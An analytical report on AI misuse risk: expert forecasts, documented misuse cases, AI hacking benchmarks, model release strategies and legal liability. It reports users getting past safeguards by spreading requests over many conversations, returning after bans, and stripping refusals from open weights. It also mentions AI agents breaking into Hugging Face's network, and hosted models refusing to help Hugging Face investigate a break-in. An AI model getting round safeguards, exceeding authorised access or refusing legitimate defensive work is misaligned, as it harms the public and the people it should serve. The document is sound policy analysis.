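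The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran this survey, had asked an earlier panel a similar question in a study published in 2025. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Models have since reached about that level, but the later panel did not raise its estimate to match. The two panels answered slightly different questions, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

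For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026 about AI harms of every kind. It asked them how likely an AI-driven event "causing the deaths of at least 50 people or $100 billion ..." was before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62 per cent chance, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks, and thought deliberate use of AI as a weapon less likely, so these figures are not forecasts of AI terrorism.

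Another question concerned an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years, which is close to Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 1 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 5 per cent if it progresses rapidly. The question also covered wars between states and AI systems that act against human wishes, so it is unknown how much of either figure is due to small actors.

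### Five biological cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of them concerned biology. The people in those five were working scientists, most of them connected to state-supported research, and none was a loner or part of a terrorist group. Anthropic could not determine whether their purpose was harmful.

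In one case, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The company traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and soon began using more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. In another case, the filters limited a bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that the help those models gave was mostly clerical. A third user got a complete grant application for poxvirus research from Claude Opus 5 in about an hour. The last two cases concerned toxins, and the filters mostly let the work through because it could equally lead to medicines.

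The cases show that trained scientists with state laboratories find AI useful and will go to some trouble to get it. They provide little evidence about small actors. Anthropic chose the cases, says they are not typical, and cannot see what anyone does with another company's open-weight model. Anthropic might also have missed a careful plotter who never mentioned his purpose, so it is only slightly reassuring that none appears among the cases. Anthropic does not treat the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat from Claude's help.

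For biology, the evidence supports a small gain for novices from mid-2025 models. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models, or one with trained biologists, so the gain could now be much larger. If a repeat trial found that 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it, that would be strong evidence that AI is removing the barrier that stopped Aum. So would a trial in which biology graduates completed the whole process with no help except AI, when similar graduates without AI could not. If novices got correct advice throughout and still failed as often as before, the case that the practical work will remain difficult would be much stronger.

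### Hacking simulated and real networks

Hacking is easier to test because an AI model can carry out the whole attack without a skilled person. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a "cyber range", a practice network on which a full attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version did so in 6 of 10.

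The apparent doubling is weak evidence of progress. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The fact that a model could finish at all is more important. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, finishing 3 times in 10 would require a success rate of about 96 per cent at each step (0.96^32 is about 0.27), and finishing 6 times in 10 would require about 98 per cent. Small improvements in reliability can therefore make a long attack much more likely to succeed.

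The same arithmetic helps the defenders of a real network. Practice ranges usually have nobody on duty to notice an intruder, cut off a machine or change the passwords. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that defenders had a 5 per cent chance of catching and expelling the attacker at each step. The attacker's chance of getting through 32 steps would be 0.95^32, or about 19 per cent. A model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time on the range would then succeed only about 12 per cent of the time. But that may be enough for a criminal who can cheaply attack a thousand companies, and real defences also fail, as they did when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's network.

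Anthropic's misuse report shows people using much weaker models than Mythos against real targets. Criminals who Anthropic suspects belong to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another part of that operation, AI agents did nearly all the work. One attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic judges that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier. That is plausible, but nobody knows what the same criminals would have managed without AI, and one student alone infected tens of millions of computers without it in 2000.

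Most of these attacks were of known kinds, such as using stolen passwords or exploiting flaws that the victims had not fixed. AI made them faster and cheaper, so its effect so far is easiest to see in financial losses. Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Even $70 billion is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the world's economic output, far below Bostrom's threshold of more than half. However, the figure covers mainly American cases, and many victims never report their losses.

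The evidence that AI gives small actors a real advantage is much stronger for hacking than for biology, but the harm demonstrated so far is theft, extortion and disruption. The case for a danger to civilisation would be stronger if models regularly completed long attacks on ranges with alert human defenders, or if a small group used AI to shut down electricity or hospitals across a region for weeks. Evidence that defenders with AI were fixing flaws faster than attackers could exploit them would weaken the case. Falling losses despite more capable models would be a good sign of this.

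### Conventional weapons as the nearer danger

Some people who study political violence think AI's help with guns, bombs and drones deserves more attention than its help with plagues. Violent people already want and understand these weapons. They can also test a rocket in a field and try again if it fails, whereas a beginner whose biological experiment fails may have no idea what went wrong.

Anthropic reports six cases of people using Claude for conventional weapons or for the buying and intelligence work behind them. A cell in northern Yemen used it in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. This closely resembles the patient technical support that Amodei fears in biology. In another case, what seems to have been a small team of Russian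 freelancers worked on a swarm of attack drones that could choose human targets and detonate without anyone's approval. They tested the software in simulation and put some of it on circuit boards. Fishman's forecast that small groups will soon use drones that choose their own targets looks more plausible given this case.

Neither group were beginners, however. Anthropic found that the weapon-makers already had the hardware and knew how to use it, and a cell with three missile programmes has far more resources than most small actors. The cases are better evidence that AI saves skilled people time than that it lets a lone attacker with no training do an engineer's work. Anthropic's filters also blocked many of the Yemeni cell's requests, but the cell got round them partly by spreading its work over many conversations.

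The more distant danger may be the larger one. When the forecasters assumed a fivefold uplift in the laboratory, their estimate of the annual risk of a major outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, the extra 0.4 percentage points would mean 400 more expected deaths a year. To cause the same expected harm, AI would have to enable about 40 conventional attacks a year, each killing ten people. Everyone would notice those attacks, and police and developers could learn from each one, but the extra risk of an outbreak could go unnoticed for decades.

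## What withholding a technology achieves, and whom it delays

A developer worried about misuse can limit who gets its model, how much of it they get, and when, rather than publishing it or withholding it entirely. Whether any of these choices makes people safer depends on how soon attackers would get a similar capability elsewhere, and on what defenders do in the meantime.

### From secrecy to full publication

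| Choice | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Nothing | Anything, unless someone steals or rebuilds the technology |
| Defender-first release | Selected defenders get access for a period before others do | Lengthen the period or stop, until the wider release |
| Hosted access | Customers send requests to the provider's computers | Watch for misuse, refuse requests, fix faults, withdraw the model |
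| Open weights without the dangerous ability | A complete model that lacks certain knowledge or skills | Publish a better version, but not recall copies |
| Open weights with safeguards | A complete model trained to refuse some requests | Publish a better version, but not recall copies |
| Full publication | Weights, code and training data | Publish a better version, but not recall copies |

A developer can start near the top of the table and move down later, but cannot move back up after publishing weights. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that different parts of a publication help different people. A paper that explains an idea mainly helps experts who can rebuild the system from it. Code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help those who could not afford the training.

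OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, in stages. It announced the model in February 2019 but held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts 264 days between the announcement and the release of the largest version. Before that release, two master's students at Brown University had built and published their own version to show that a malicious person could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them.

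The students showed that withholding GPT-2 would not stop a capable team for long, but most people could not have repeated their work in 2019, so it might still have stopped others. Some of the criticism of OpenAI was also inconsistent. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected to the delay by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his team published a similar model in full, he said that such models were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness. GPT-2 was so weak by today's standards that its release is a poor guide to what would happen with a model that could do serious damage.

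In April 2026 Anthropic made a defender-first release of Claude Mythos Preview, giving it only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had an equally good model. In September OpenAI instead offered GPT-6 Astra to the public in a form that refuses advanced hacking requests, and said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios. OpenAI's arrangement is possible only with a hosted model, where the provider can treat the same request differently depending on who sends it.

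A developer that wants to publish weights could first try to remove a dangerous ability, for example by leaving certain material out of the training data. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, and RAND found that removing the safeguards from open-weight models is easy and cheap. It should be harder to get dangerous knowledge out of a model that never learned it. Amodei's July post for Anthropic mentions promising research on "modular" training, which would presumably let a developer leave out the part of a model that holds a dangerous skill. But removing the ability would also make the model less useful for legitimate virology, and someone with enough data might teach the model what was left out.

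### Risk compared with what?

Critics of withholding often reply that the dangerous information is already on the internet. The idea of marginal risk turns this reply into something researchers can test. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, compare open models with closed ones as well as with older technologies such as web search. They propose six steps for estimating the marginal risk:

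1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could build new defences.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. One study of biological risk, for instance, did not establish how much danger existed before open models. None of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the danger, though being incomplete did not make them wrong.

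They also assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models had made these much easier to create and no good defence was expected soon. The risk from automated searches for software flaws seemed low to them. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open one.

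That second judgement was reasonable in early 2024, but it depended on a stated assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. By July 2026, British and American government testers had found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once given access. An estimate of marginal risk can therefore go out of date in about two and a half years, while weights published because of it stay in circulation.

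The answer also depends on what a release is compared with. Suppose that each new open model makes a plot 10 per cent more likely to succeed than the last. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, but after ten releases the plot is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed (1.1^10). Shevlane and Dafoe recommend that researchers ignore the argument that somebody else would soon publish the same thing, and ask what decision they would want everyone in the field to make. This avoids the gradual build-up of risk, though a developer that follows the advice alone may lose customers without preventing anything.

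Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not a complete guide to releasing a model, because it does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness and cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Because anyone can alter such models, ordinary safety tests with the safeguards in place would have been of little use. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how its researchers instead took the attacker's role, training gpt-oss further to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They then compared the result with other models.

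The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both subjects. It might have slightly increased what people could do in biology compared with other open models, but it was not a large advance on them. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish.

The comparison with open models measures marginal risk, because someone who wanted an unrestricted model could already download one of them. The comparison with o3 shows only that gpt-oss fell below a limit OpenAI had set for itself. That limit was not especially low, given how well o3 had done on virology questions.

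This is a much better test than asking an unaltered model dangerous questions, and other developers could copy it. Its main weakness is that "worst case" meant the worst that OpenAI's staff could achieve in 2025. Someone who downloaded gpt-oss then can still alter it in 2030, with better tools and cheaper computers. OpenAI also tested its own product, so the result would be more convincing if outsiders with no stake in the release had tried as well.

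### How many months withholding buys

Keeping a model's weights private delays the public only until someone else publishes a comparable model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January (*Open-weight models*). It based this on an index that combines many tests, and the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate was three months, so the two figures don't show the lag shrinking.

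In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models from February 2026. In longer simulated attacks, it was closer to a closed model from November 2025. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warns that the estimate covers only hacking and does not show how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest advances it has seen.

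Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places a later open model, GLM-5.3, at the upper end of AISI's range. The difference could mean that closed models have pulled ahead again, or just that Barry and AISI use different tests.

How far Kimi K3 lags behind the leading American models depends on the task. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 76 per cent for the leading American models. Those models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none. But on the 32-step practice network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. Mythos Preview had managed three out of ten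 in April, and a difference that small could easily be chance. A developer that withheld a model because of its result on the flaw test would seem to have delayed others for a long time, while one that withheld it because of its result on the practice network might have delayed them by about three months.

The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of the hacking work. The gap between what an ordinary criminal could get from Kimi K3 and from a closed model was therefore probably narrower than the gap in scores.

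Even when a model's weights are public, many people may lack the hardware to run it. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips, which few individuals or small hospitals own. They can pay a company to run it for them, and prices are falling. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model was less capable. Low prices matter most to attackers who can fail many times and keep trying.

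### Commey's model of who is delayed

Some groups wait much longer than others for a substitute, which an average lag doesn't show. An intelligence agency might steal the weights within weeks, while a small water company might not get a usable model for years. Commey's mathematical model of this difference has three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals; defenders, such as the many people who maintain software; and opportunists, who would misuse a capability only if it were easy to get.

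Commey assumes that members of each group find a substitute at a constant rate λ, so the chance that a member has found one within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). He sets λ at 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, an average wait of about 1.05 years, and at 0.70 for defenders, an average of about 1.43 years. He chose these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

If the developer publishes the model at once, everyone has it. The release therefore adds most to the people who would otherwise have gone without:

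| Group | Assumed rate a year | Have a substitute after one year of restriction | Share of the capability's value that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunists | Near 0 | Almost none | Nearly all |

On these figures, withholding hurts defenders more than it hurts the most dangerous adversaries. Supporters of open weights often make this argument, and the model shows that it can be right. It holds only if the capability is about equally useful to both groups. If the capability were more than about 1.3 times (e^0.25) as useful to sophisticated adversaries as to defenders, release would help those adversaries more.

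The table also shows that withholding a technology delays opportunists most, because they have no other way to get it. The angry loner whom Amodei fears is an opportunist, while Aum Shinrikyo, with its money and scientists, would have been closer to a sophisticated adversary. "They will get it anyway" is therefore a better argument about states than about most small actors.

Whether release does more good than harm depends on what each group does with the capability. Suppose defenders would prevent 10 units of harm with it, sophisticated adversaries would cause 8, and opportunists would cause 2. After a year, release prevents 50 per cent of the 10 units, or 5.0. It adds 39 per cent of the 8, or 3.1 units, from sophisticated adversaries and about 2 from opportunists, so the harm and the benefit almost cancel. If opportunists could cause 20 units, as they might with a biological weapon, release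 would do far more harm than good. These numbers are invented, but they show that the answer can depend mainly on the group with the fewest resources.

Commey's assumption about opportunists fits poorly with the evidence on open models. If a rival publishes a comparable model after six months, opportunists can download it like anyone else. If the average wait is six months, opportunists find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year, and about 86 per cent would have one after a year. Withholding the original model would delay them, but not for long. Commey acknowledges that his model leaves out events that affect all groups at once, and the publication of a rival's weights is one such event. Opportunists' rate of finding substitutes stays near zero only if every developer with a comparable model also withholds it, which is hard to arrange for the reasons behind the unilateralist's curse.

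Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions to see which policy does best overall. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, a defender-first release in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These shares depend on the range of assumptions Commey allowed, so they should not be read as probabilities. The share for controlled access rose to 32 per cent with a wider range and fell to 8 per cent with a narrower one.

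Safeguards perform well in the model even though sophisticated adversaries can remove them, because they still discourage some opportunists. But the model's users have to enter their own estimate of how much harm a catastrophe would do. Someone who thinks publication could lead to civilisation-scale harm will enter a very large loss, and controlled access will then come out as the best option however quickly adversaries find substitutes. The model can help people see what they disagree about, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

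### Whether defenders can finish in time

A defender-first release gives chosen defenders exclusive access to a capability for a window of τ (tau) years. It helps only if they turn that access into working protection before the window closes and before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute. Commey calls the rate at which defenders turn access into protection μ (mu).

The chance that defenders finish in a short interval dt at time t is μe^(−μt)dt. The chance that adversaries still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up all the intervals from the start of the window to its end gives

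chance of success = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If defenders take six months on average, μ is 2 a year. With Commey's assumed λ of 0.95 and a six-month window, the first factor is 2 ÷ 2.95, or 0.68, and the second is 1 − e^(−1.475), or 0.77. Multiplying them gives a chance of success of about 52 per cent.

Doubling the window helps less than doubling the speed at which defenders work. Extending it from six months to a year raises the chance to 64 per cent, and even a window that never closed would give only 68 per cent, because adversaries would sometimes find a substitute first. If defenders worked twice as fast, the original six months would give 74 per cent. Money for testing and installing fixes may therefore do more good than extra months of secrecy. If a rival published a comparable model after four months, the window would effectively end then, and the chance would fall to about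 42 per cent.

The formula treats the defenders as one organisation. A developer is likely to select large companies with good security teams, and a fix that reaches them does nothing for a hospital running old software that nobody maintains. Giving more defenders access would protect more of the world, but any of them could leak the model. If each of 50 recipients had a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39 per cent. Commey leaves out leaks, so his formula is too optimistic in this respect.

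Governments have begun to organise the work of fixing software flaws after they are discovered. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks flaws found with AI and passes them to government and to companies that run essential services. The announcement did not include figures on how quickly the flaws get fixed, which are needed to estimate μ.

### Whether attack or defence gains more from access

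The July letter's signatories and Amodei disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe think the answer differs between fields, and that AI researchers have relied too heavily on ideas from computer security, where openness often works well. When someone publishes a software flaw, the software's maker learns what to fix. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, sometimes days. The fix solves the problem completely, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of machines. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, so publishing it helps them relatively little.

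Few other weaknesses are as easy to repair. In 2003 a researcher published a flaw in the master-key systems that many hotels and offices use, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks building by building. A blueprint for a uranium-enrichment machine helps someone build a bomb without helping anyone build better shelters. AI can also exploit ordinary habits, such as trusting a familiar voice. Criminals have already used a computer-generated imitation of a chief executive's voice to obtain money, and a software update cannot change people's habit of recognising one another by voice.

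Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. They call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A state with its own researchers is above it, and someone who cannot follow the instructions is below it. AI may widen the zone at the lower end by helping less skilled people apply what they find. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will aid misuse more than protection in a significant fraction of cases. They consider only security, so publication could still be worthwhile in those cases for its other benefits.

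Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both become more capable. In their simplest model of hacking, a system has N undiscovered flaws. Attackers find A of them at random, and defenders find and fix D. The number that attackers can use is

usable flaws = A × (N − D) ÷ N

Suppose there are 100 flaws. If attackers and defenders each find 10, they probably have only one in common, which leaves attackers 9 they can use. If each side finds 50, attackers can use 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to 9, and if each finds all 100, attackers have none left. Better tools for both sides therefore help attackers at first, and help defenders only once they have found nearly all the flaws.

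The same formula shows what a defender-first release would have to achieve. Suppose each side starts by finding 10 of the 100 flaws, which leaves attackers with 9 they can use, and a new AI model raises the number its users find to 50. If defenders get the model first, attackers can use only 5 flaws during the head start. Once attackers get it too, they can use 25. To leave attackers no better off than before the release, defenders would have to find and fix at least 82 flaws during the head start. If it ends before they have done so, everyone could be less safe than if nobody had built the model.

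That conclusion is too pessimistic if both sides use the same model, because the model will tend to find the same flaws for both. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that this would favour defenders, and they consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. In the long run, they think defenders would clearly gain if their tools found most flaws faster than programmers created new ones. The analysis also assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find, which is optimistic for a factory that cannot stop its machines to install an update.

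Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but there are reasons to expect defenders to fare worse against them. A vaccine can't be sent out like a software update. Scientists have to design and test it, factories have to make it, and health workers have to give it to people one at a time. The first authorised Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year despite enormous spending, and much of the world waited longer. Some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine. This is why Amodei doubts that wide access would favour defenders in biology.

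Months of delay therefore help much more against hacking than against a pandemic. A six-month head start may be enough to fix the worst flaws in widely used software. It would hardly be enough to begin making a vaccine, and nobody would know which vaccine to make before the attack. Defences that work against many diseases, such as cleaner indoor air, would be more like fixing most software flaws in advance, but they take years to install. For a dangerous ability in biology, a developer would do better to remove it before publishing the model's weights, or to keep the model hosted and give approved scientists fuller access, than to rely on a short delay before general release.

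### What a release review would have to measure

Commey lists six quantities that his model needs and that nobody has measured. A developer or regulator reviewing a release could at least begin to estimate them:

| Quantity | A way to estimate it |
|---|---|
| How soon sophisticated adversaries would get an adequate substitute | Test rival models on the specific dangerous task, and track thefts and resold access |
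| How soon, and at what cost, ordinary defenders would get one | Ask hospitals, small firms and volunteer programmers to obtain and run one |
| How long defenders take to turn access into protection | Record when they receive the model, finish a fix and install it |
| How many attackers need easy public access, and how much harm they would do | Run trials with novices, and study detected misuse |
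| How much protection wider participation adds, and what attack and defence each cost | Count the flaws that outside users fix, and compare the costs |
| How often safeguards block honest defenders, and how soon a provider can make an exception | Keep records of refusals, and rehearse an emergency |

The fourth quantity matters most for civilisation-scale harm and is the hardest to estimate, because the attackers in question have not yet acted and most never will. The last quantity is easier to estimate. Hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in, which shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. Providers have records of refusals and could publish totals without revealing what anyone asked.

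A review also has to cover the particular ability in question. Four months is an average across many kinds of test, and AISI's four to seven months is for hacking. Neither figure measures how long an open model would take to match a closed one at planning laboratory work. The developer also should not be the only judge, because hosted access protects its subscription income, while open weights may help it attract users or undercut a competitor. Commey points out that either interest can lead a company to a choice that is bad for everyone else.

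Commey also recommends stating in advance what would reopen the decision. Possible reasons include a comparable foreign model, a steep fall in the cost of running one, evidence that people are removing the safeguards, or a failure by the chosen defenders to install the fixes they promised. A developer that hosts its model can respond by changing who has access, while one that has published the weights can apply what it learns only to its next model.

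## How the law divides liability for misuse

A developer that skips a review of its decision to release a technology may face a harsher one in court. After an attack, the victims' families can sue, and a jury will examine the decision knowing how it turned out.

Suppose a dozen people use a hosted AI model to prepare an attack that kills 1,000. The developer's tests had shown that the model could help with such an attack, but the developer released it without a filter that would have blocked most dangerous requests. The attackers are dead or penniless, so the victims' families sue the developer. In the United States they would probably claim negligence, which is mostly state law made by judges, so the outcome could differ between California and Texas. They would have to prove a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and damage.

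### Duty, breach, causation and damage

People generally owe reasonable care to anyone their own conduct puts at risk, but have no general duty to protect strangers from other people's crimes. The developer would argue that the danger came from the attackers, and the families would answer that the release was the developer's own act. Courts do impose a duty to protect others from crimes in some relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. An AI company doesn't have a therapist's relationship with its customers and rarely knows who is in danger, so the families would have a stronger argument based on the release itself.

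For breach, many courts use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the amount by which it lowers the chance of harm, and L is the size of the harm. At $10 million a death, L is $10 billion. Suppose the filter costs $20 million and would stop half of such attacks. If the chance of an attack was 1 in 100, the filter was worth $50 million and leaving it out was negligent. If the chance was 1 in 1,000, the filter was worth only $5 million and the developer would win. Expert witnesses would be arguing about the chance of an attack, which nobody can measure. The families would have a stronger case if the developer had broken its own published safety policy, or if its competitors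 all used such a filter, though neither fact would settle the matter.

The claimants must then show that the attack would probably have failed if the filter had cut the attackers off. If the model made success R times as likely, the chance that it made the difference is 1 − 1 ÷ R. This passes 50 per cent only when R is more than 2, and American courts have applied the same doubling test in cases about drugs and chemicals. Hong and colleagues estimated an R of 1.4 for novices in the laboratory, which gives a chance of 29 per cent and is too low. An R of 5 would give 80 per cent. Chat records might prove the point directly, for example by showing that the attackers were stuck until the model helped. The developer could still reply that the attackers would have switched to a rival's model, and if the jury believed this, the claim could fail.

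The developer's last defence on causation is that the attackers' crime broke the chain between its carelessness and the deaths. Earlier courts often accepted this defence, reasoning, as Hart and Honoré later did, that a free and deliberate act breaks the chain. In a Kentucky case from 1910, a railway's tank car spilled petrol into a street and a man lit it with a match. The court held that the railway was liable if the man had been careless, but not if he had meant to start a fire. Under the modern rule, as stated in the American Law Institute's influential summary of the case law, a crime does not break the chain if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

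Courts have differed on whether others can be held liable for terrorist attacks. The Port Authority, which owned the World Trade Center, and victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued companies that made the fertiliser ingredient in the bombs used in Oklahoma City and in the 1993 attack on the Center. Federal appeal courts rejected both claims, partly because the bombers' crimes broke the chain of causation. But in 2003 a federal judge refused to dismiss claims that airlines had screened the 11 September hijackers carelessly and that Boeing had made cockpit doors too weak. In 2005 a New York jury put 68 per cent of the fault for the 1993 bombing on the Port Authority and 32 per cent on the terrorists. Consultants had warned the authority years earlier about a car bomb in the garage. New York's highest court threw out the verdict in 2011 because the authority had a public body's immunity.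 The fertiliser makers sold an ordinary product and had no particular reason to suspect these buyers. A developer whose own tests had identified the danger is closer to the Port Authority.

When an attack kills 1,000 people, the damage is easy to prove. Deciding who pays is harder, because the attackers can't. Some states would make the developer pay the whole award, while others would make it pay only a share equal to the percentage of fault the jury assigned to it.

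### The same attack with open weights

If the developer had published the weights, almost every step of the families' case would change. The developer could argue that publishing them is speech protected by the First Amendment, and courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable for what readers do. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who nearly died after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. In 1997 another allowed a claim against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but that publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help murderers. No AI company would concede that. However, it is unclear whether a file of numbers counts as speech.

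Once the weights are public, the provider can't rely on a filter on its own computers, so the families would have to argue that publishing the weights was itself careless. That claim is broader, because the jury would have to weigh all the benefits of an open model against the danger. Their case would also be harder to prove, because no company has a record of what the attackers asked.

The attackers, or a stranger on the internet, may also have altered the model. A manufacturer can often escape liability if someone else substantially changed its product after the sale. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker hurt his hand in a moulding machine after the factory had cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court held that the maker was not liable for the altered design, even if it could have foreseen the change. Removing a model's refusals looks very similar. Courts in some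 other states do hold makers responsible for changes they should have expected, and every developer of open weights should expect someone to remove the refusals.

Proposed laws leave the same gap. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model state bill that treats the developer of a leading model as its manufacturer "except where a third party has substantially altered the model". If removing the model's refusals counts as a substantial alteration, liability could pass to an anonymous person with no money. The bill would be stronger if it kept the developer liable for alterations that are cheap, common and predictable.

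Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from December 2026, software counts as a product, and a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the maker's liability. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but companies that publish model weights to attract customers will probably dispute whether their releases count as commercial.

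A developer may currently face less risk of being sued if it gives up control of its model than if it keeps control and makes a mistake. This is the wrong incentive if the model is dangerous.

### Gun makers and social networks

AI companies will point to two recent Supreme Court rulings. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack that killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal law against helping terrorists, because the group had used their sites to recruit and raise money. All nine justices ruled for the companies. The Court reasoned that the sites were open to everyone and the companies had done nothing special for the group or the attack, so failing to remove terrorists did not amount to knowingly giving them substantial help.

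In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico accused gun makers of knowingly supplying dealers who sold to traffickers. The federal Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. Mexico relied on one of the law's exceptions, which covers companies that knowingly break laws on the sale of guns. The Supreme Court unanimously found that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers aided illegal sales, since indifference to what dealers did was not enough.

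Both rulings concern aiding and abetting, which requires the defendant to take a conscious part in the wrong. Negligence requires only carelessness, so neither ruling would defeat the families' claim. The rulings do make it very hard to treat an AI company as the terrorists' accomplice for offering them the same service as everyone else.

AI developers have no statute like the one that protects gun makers. They may try to use Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites such as Twitter from liability for what their users post. But a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model, and the law's two main sponsors have said they did not mean it to cover such answers. The gun industry got its protection after cities began suing it, which suggests that AI companies might ask Congress for a similar law if they start losing in court.

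### Suits over violence by users

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and young brother at home, then five children and an education assistant at a school, before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its automated tools and staff flagged discussions of violence. It considered telling the Canadian police but concluded that the account did not meet its threshold for doing so. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) reports that she later got round the ban with a second account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

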